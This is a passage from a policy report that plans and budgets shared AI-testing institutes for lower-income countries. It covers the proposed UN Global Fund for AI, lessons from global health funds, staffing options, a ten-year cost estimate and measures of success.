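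Supervised access at a trusted institute would meet most of these concerns. A Kenyan evaluator could spend two weeks in London, run 400 Kiswahili questions on an unreleased model using the British institute's computers, and take home the scores and a list of faults, but not the model or the full transcripts. The developer would support one institute instead of 30 governments. The EU's rules for outside experts are a useful template. The Commission checks for business ties with the developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the experts must maintain confidentiality and follow security procedures throughout their appointment.

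Such an arrangement requires the developer's agreement and depends on the host keeping its own access. If the Kenyan evaluator had arrived in mid-September 2026, there might have been no new American models to test. The host might also limit what the evaluator could publish, so the two governments should agree beforehand which findings the Kenyan health ministry may act on and how soon. At a minimum, the evaluator should be free to tell the ministry "do not buy this version yet", even when the host in London requires the reasons to stay confidential.

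## What would a comparable investment in AI oversight look like?

An evaluator who visits London can test only what the British host can access. A government that wants its own evaluators has to pay for them every year, as it pays for epidemiologists and medicine inspectors. The United Nations has proposed a global fund for AI capacity in lower-income countries, but it would mainly help them use AI.

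### The proposed Global Fund for AI

In July 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). The proposal sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity".

| Tier | What a typical country has | Rules on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Little computing, unreliable power and internet, few experts | Few or none |
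| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or government, pilots in health and education | New and often fragmented |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres, start-ups, stronger university courses | Begin to cover ethics and human rights |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | AI in wide use, national computing platforms, a skilled workforce | Cover discrimination, privacy and security |
| 4, "AI developers" | Its own large models and cutting-edge research | Adapt to new risks |

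The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. To reach tier 1, a country needs what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible capacity" of skilled people, computing, data and existing models it can adapt. The country would also write a national strategy and open an AI centre to manage shared equipment, train people and work out which sectors need AI.

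Guterres's plan reserves no money for testing or oversight. The plan lists better-informed regulators as an expected benefit, but the national centre's listed duties do not include evaluating models, and a country could reach tier 3 without running a test. If the fund had $3 billion and gave safety the same share as India's AI program originally did, about 0.2 percent, it would spend $6 million on safety worldwide.

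At a summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, Guterres said the meeting could help every country check whether AI systems work safely in local conditions, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said a few days earlier that many countries cannot test models built elsewhere. Gill added that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, as Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports. A testing unit in a low-income country may therefore have no response team to contact when it finds a security flaw.

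The summit's participants proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These pools would help people build and adapt models, but computing is one of the smallest costs of testing a clinic chatbot.

The fund has made little visible progress. In February 2026 Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion (UN News' *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all* (2026)). UN India lists its purposes as skills, data, affordable computing and "inclusive ecosystems". In July he said he would soon present recommendations for it (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)). In late November it was still a proposal, and no government or company appears to have publicly pledged money to it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and *A Defining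 Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the fund among the initiatives his successor will have to carry forward.

American funding looks unlikely. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that talks on AI must not drift towards global governance (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The United States might object less to a fund for training and computers than to one that also paid for oversight. The next UN dialogue on AI governance meets in New York in May 2027 (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’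 Summary finally published*) and would be an obvious occasion for pledges.

Guterres also suggested ways to raise money without relying on aid budgets, such as having technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of their transactions. At the lower rate, raising $1 billion would take $10 trillion in transactions. His precedent is the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. It is a tax in the countries that use it, whereas the platforms could stop donating at any time.

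Vaccine bonds are another precedent. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to Gavi for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges so that Gavi can spend the money early. A legally binding ten-year pledge would protect a testing unit from the sudden donor exits that hurt health programs in 2025, though the unit would have little use for early money because most of its costs are monthly salaries.

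### What older funds got right and wrong

Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asked what a new AI fund could learn from older ones. They looked for features shared by successful funds in health, climate, infrastructure and technology, then examined nine funds more closely: Gavi, the Global Fund, the Green Climate Fund, the Global Environment Facility, the Adaptation Fund, the UN Technology Bank, the Global Infrastructure Facility, the Global Financing Facility and the Just Transition Transaction. They chose funds with very different purposes, reasoning that a feature found in both vaccine and climate funds might also suit AI.

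They proposed fairly specific rules based on these features. No contributor should have more than 20 percent of the votes, and independent experts should review every proposal. Donors should pledge for three to five years at a time, and the fund should hold enough cash to cover 12 months of planned spending. Each country would write its own investment case and receive a first grant for 12 months, with more money after a review. For computing, no vendor should get more than 25 percent.

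The white paper also describes two ways funds go wrong. Companies can gain too much influence, as when drug makers with seats on Gavi's board kept pricing data opaque. A narrow group of donors can impose its own priorities, as when indicators chosen by the Global Fund's donors displaced local health targets in Liberia.

Velasco and colleagues call their findings hypotheses, and the evidence supports nothing stronger. They looked mainly at well-known funds that had survived, so they can't tell whether failed funds had the same features. They also link the Global Fund's use of measurable targets to a 73 percent fall in AIDS deaths in the countries it supported between 2002 and 2023. But HIV drugs became far cheaper and better over the same years, so this comparison doesn't show how much the targets contributed.

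Some of the rules would also have been too weak for the health research cases. NIH's ban on research in South Africa lasted nearly 18 months, so a 12-month reserve would have run out before it ended. The same reserve would have covered only half of the two-year delay to DELTAS. The 20 percent limit applies to votes, so a donor could still supply half the money and leave. A review after 12 months may suit a country that is buying computers, but a testing unit could spend most of that time hiring.

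The framework from Velasco and colleagues covers data, computing and algorithms. They acknowledge that skilled people and governance are essential but leave them out, even though these make up almost all of a testing unit.

Health officials had already criticized some of the same funds. The Lusaka Agenda, a 2023 statement from a review co-chaired by Kenya and Norway, covered six global health initiatives, including Gavi and the Global Fund. It responded to long-standing complaints that each fund had its own application forms, deadlines and indicators, and that money for single diseases often paid for systems separate from the national one. It called on funds to strengthen primary health care, help countries move towards paying for services themselves, work together on reaching people who miss out, coordinate their operations, and cooperate on research and regional manufacturing. The agenda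 is not binding, so donors can endorse it without changing their application forms.

An AI fund could easily repeat these mistakes. A health ministry might receive one grant for language data from Germany, another for a trial from the Gates Foundation and a third for an AI centre from the UN, and have to write a separate report for each. Guterres recognized the risk of duplication and proposed a forum where donors would compare their plans every quarter. A stricter rule would help more. The medicines regulator or health ministry would write one plan and one annual report for its testing unit, and every donor would accept them.

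### Three ways to organize the testers

Suppose ten lower-income countries want to test AI products and have some say over frontier models. They could build a national institute each, share one regional institute with a small team of testers in every country, or send people to work in existing institutes such as Britain's. The costs below use the assumptions in the next part.

| | National institute in each country | Regional institute with national cells | Fellowships in existing institutes |
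|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $5.3 million for ten units of ten people | $6.5 million | $1.9 million for 20 one-year places |
| Speed | One to three years, depending on each national budget | About a year by agreement between ministries, much longer by treaty | Months, once a host agrees |
| Retention | Weak where civil service pay is low | Better at the center, but the center may drain the cells | Depends on a job waiting at home |
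| Independence | Exposed to pressure from its own government | Harder for one minister to silence, but exposed to a dominant donor | Low, because the host chooses the work and may restrict publication |
| Leverage | One country's purchases | Ten countries' purchases and one shared test | Almost none, apart from contacts |

The ten national units cost about 80 percent as much as the regional model but need 100 recruits instead of 70, and none would be large enough to run long hacking tests as well as its ordinary work. If every country hired 30 specialists, as the regional center would, the annual cost would rise to about $37 million and the ten countries would need 300 specialists, around three times the technical staff of the British institute. A national institute makes more sense in a very large country such as India, Nigeria or Brazil.

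Fellowships are the quickest and cheapest option, and Fogarty's experience suggests that they work when the fellow has a post to return to. But fellowships alone don't create a team. If 40 percent of 20 fellows join a public testing unit, as in the earlier staffing estimate, the ten countries together gain eight people a year, fewer than one each.

The regional model has the best balance, but it could cause a brain drain from the national cells to the regional center. If the center pays engineers $70,000 and a national cell pays $30,000, every vacancy at the center will attract applicants from the cells. With 30 staff and 20 percent turnover, the center has six vacancies a year. If people from the cells filled all of them, the cells would lose 15 percent of their 40 staff each year on top of their other losses. To limit this, the center could fill half of its posts with people on three-year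 loans from the cells, paying them the higher salary while their ministries keep their jobs open.

A single center can also fail everyone who depends on it at once, as the African Academy of Sciences did when it stopped managing grants. The founding agreement should name a second institution that would pay salaries and keep the test data if the host got into trouble.

Experience with medicine regulation moderately supports the regional idea. Through ZaZiBoNa and AVAREF, countries have shared assessments for years while still making their own decisions. But those schemes borrow assessors from national regulators for meetings a few times a year, so they are not evidence that ten governments would keep paying for a permanent staff of 30. The countries could therefore start with fellowships in the first few months, hire the national cells next, and enlarge the center only once it has work that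 the cells can't do.

### A ten-year budget for ten countries

The budget assumes ten national cells of four people and a regional center that grows to 30. It uses 2026 prices and rests on these assumptions:

- each post in a national cell costs $30,000 a year and each post at the center costs $70,000;
- each cell spends $40,000 a year on access to models and secure storage, as in the earlier national budget;
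- the center spends $750,000 a year on computing and model access, enough for 50 hacking tests at $15,000 each;
- each country has $60,000 a year to pay nurses, translators and graders, enough for about nine tests the size of the Kiswahili exercise;
- 40 cell members each make one $5,000 trip a year to the center, and five people a year spend six months at a foreign institute for $40,000 each;
- rent, accounting, audits and legal advice add 20 percent.

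| Item | Cost per year at full size |
|---|---|
| 40 staff in national cells | $1,200,000 |
| Model access and storage for the cells | $400,000 |
| 30 staff at the center | $2,100,000 |
| Computing and model access at the center | $750,000 |
| Nurses, translators and graders | $600,000 |
| Travel and placements abroad | $400,000 |
| Overheads | $1,090,000 |
| Total | $6,540,000 |

The center runs at half size for two years, so the institute costs $4.83 million in each of those years. Over ten years the total is about $62 million. A reserve of one year's full costs adds $6.5 million, which the members keep if it goes unused.

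Member governments pay for their own cells, including the cells' share of overheads, from the first year. From the fourth year they also pay 10 percent of all other costs, a share that rises by ten percentage points a year.

| Year | Total cost | Members pay | Donors pay | Members' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (each) | $4.83 million | $1.92 million | $2.91 million | 40% |
| 3 | $6.54 million | $1.92 million | $4.62 million | 29% |
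| 4 | $6.54 million | $2.38 million | $4.16 million | 36% |
| 7 | $6.54 million | $3.77 million | $2.77 million | 58% |
| 10 | $6.54 million | $5.15 million | $1.39 million | 79% |

The members' share falls in the third year because the center reaches full size while their payments stay the same. An average country pays $192,000 in the first year and about $515,000 in the tenth, though richer members could pay more so that poorer ones pay less. Donors contribute about $30 million over the decade, plus the reserve. If every donor left at the start of the fifth year and the members kept to their payment schedule, the reserve would cover the gap for nearly two years.

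Two of the assumptions could easily be wrong. If the center had to pay $140,000 to keep its engineers, the ten-year total would rise to about $85 million. If computing cost ten times as much, the total would more than double, to about $135 million. Hacking tests of strong models could well become that expensive, so the center should limit its spending on them and rely on published results from Britain or the United States for the rest.

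H3Africa, the African genetics program, is a good comparison because it also lasted about a decade. It cost $176 million across 30 countries, or $5.9 million per country, compared with $6.2 million per country in the budget proposed here. The ten-year budget, including its reserve, is $68.5 million, which is about the size of the second phase of DELTAS ($70 million for 14 research consortia) and less than one year of the British institute's funding (about $88 million). The health programs bought more durable things, since a store of DNA samples can be useful for decades and most AI test results are out of date within a year.

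Donors' $36 million, including the reserve, would be 1.2 percent of a $3 billion Global Fund for AI. Five regional institutes covering 50 countries would take about 6 percent. This seems a modest share to spend on checking the safety of the systems the rest of the money pays for.

### How to tell whether it worked

Current proposals mostly measure progress in ways that would not show whether a country can test a chatbot. Guterres's examples of milestones that could trigger debt relief are installing basic computing, training a set number of AI professionals and writing a national strategy by a deadline. As evidence that training works, he cites a German program for officials in which over 87 percent of graduates "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". That figure does not show what the graduates can now do, and it is hard to know what any one of them contributed to a strategy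 that a government adopted. The measures Velasco and colleagues suggest include the share of the workforce in AI jobs and how much of its computing capacity a country uses.

| Measure | What counts | Target after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run without outside help | The cell wrote or translated the tasks, ran them, graded the answers and reported | Four a year in each country |
| Staff still in post | People from the first group of 40 who still work in a cell or at the center | Half |
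| Core costs from member states | Money from national budgets, excluding donor money passed through them | 43% |
| Decisions changed by a finding | The ministry did something different after seeing the result | One a year in each country |
| Accuracy | Dangerous answers caught in a blind check | 80% |

Keeping half of the original staff for five years means losing only about 13 percent of those remaining each year, which is an ambitious target for engineers. The institute should publish the retention rate for each country, because the overall rate could be half even if one country's cell had lost everyone.

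The number of decisions that tests change is the most important measure and the easiest to manipulate. A ministry could count these changes honestly by writing down what it intends to do before it sees a test result, for example "buy the chatbot for 200 clinics", and comparing that with what it did afterwards. Tests that confirm a good decision also have value, and a strict quota for changed decisions could tempt testers to exaggerate faults. But if ten countries ran 40 tests a year and none changed a decision, either the testers would be choosing the wrong products or nobody would be reading the reports, and funders should find out why before renewing the grant.

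### Is it worth doing?

The same money could save more lives if spent on malaria programs. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, has estimated that the best of these save a life for roughly $5,000, so $62 million would save about 12,400 lives, or 1,240 a year. Suppose nurses in the ten countries use a chatbot in 20 million consultations with children each year, and testing cuts its dangerous answers from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. If nurses catch nine in ten of the dangerous answers and one in 100 of the rest kills a child, testing saves 300 lives a year. The institute would match the malaria programs only if the chatbot reached more than 80 million consultations a year. The chatbot figures are guesses, and the share of dangerous answers that nurses miss and the share of those that kill a child could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Testing might also prevent a rarer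 disaster, such as an attack that shuts down hospitals, but nobody can estimate that benefit well.

On this evidence, a donor should not move money from malaria nets to AI testing. However, most of the money that could fund testing would never have gone to nets, because governments and companies are already raising it to spread AI. The choice is whether to spend a few percent of it on finding out which products are dangerous. The case for testing gets stronger as AI spreads, because more patients then depend on the products.

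A few good institutes could test models for hacking and weapons knowledge and publish the results for everyone, but countries still need their own testers, mainly because of language. In November 2026, the UN-supported Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that models perform much worse in many languages and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarizes these findings and the panel's case for test questions written with native speakers. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that the panel advises testing systems in local languages and dialects before public services use them.

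Countries can still share much of this work. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's finding that data has the highest reuse value of any AI investment and currently attracts the least money. Ministries could pool test questions in a shared language, but each country still needs people to do the local checks that reliance requires and to advise the minister. Four people may be enough for this, and 30 are not needed. Rich countries are not reliable models either. Boechat reports that 83 percent of OECD members have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 percent require a risk assessment before a system goes into use.

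The pace of AI is a more serious problem. The center reaches full size in its third year, and at three generations of frontier models a year, six will have been released by then. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR measured, it would grow about a hundredfold in those two years. Any hacking test designed at the start would be useless, and the staff might need different skills. Velasco and colleagues similarly warn that rigid long-term commitments to infrastructure could tie countries to approaches that become obsolete.

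This is a good reason to keep the center small and review its work every year, but a weaker reason to delay the national cells, because much of what they build does not depend on a particular model. A list of nurses who can grade answers in Hausa, a contract that lets the ministry retest a product, and a monitored address for incident reports will still be useful with the next generation of models. Similarly, Nigeria's polio staff had never trained for an Ebola outbreak in Lagos, but they knew how to run an emergency center. AI models may also take over part of the testing, which would let a small team do more, provided it can tell when the models' grading is wrong.

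A weak institute could do harm by giving false assurance. Suppose one in four available chatbots is dangerous. A ministry that has no way to test them might be cautious and install a chatbot in only 100 clinics, so on average 25 clinics would get a dangerous product. If an institute tests the chatbot first but catches only half of the dangerous ones, and the ministry trusts a pass enough to install the product in 500 clinics, the average rises to about 63 clinics, because one chatbot in eight is both dangerous and approved. The test provides real information, but the ministry does more harm by trusting it too much. To do no more harm than the cautious ministry, the institute would have to catch at least 80 percent of dangerous products.

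The institute can reduce this risk by publishing its error rate from blind checks and by refusing to call any product "safe". Each report should list what the testers did not examine, such as other languages or advice for pregnant women. The ministry can expand from 100 clinics to 200 and then to 500, with a new test before each expansion. It also needs a way to reverse its decision. At the Bridgetown summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a buyer's ability to cut off an AI system should be a condition of the sale. A ministry with that right could approve a product on imperfect evidence and switch it off when the first bad reports came in.
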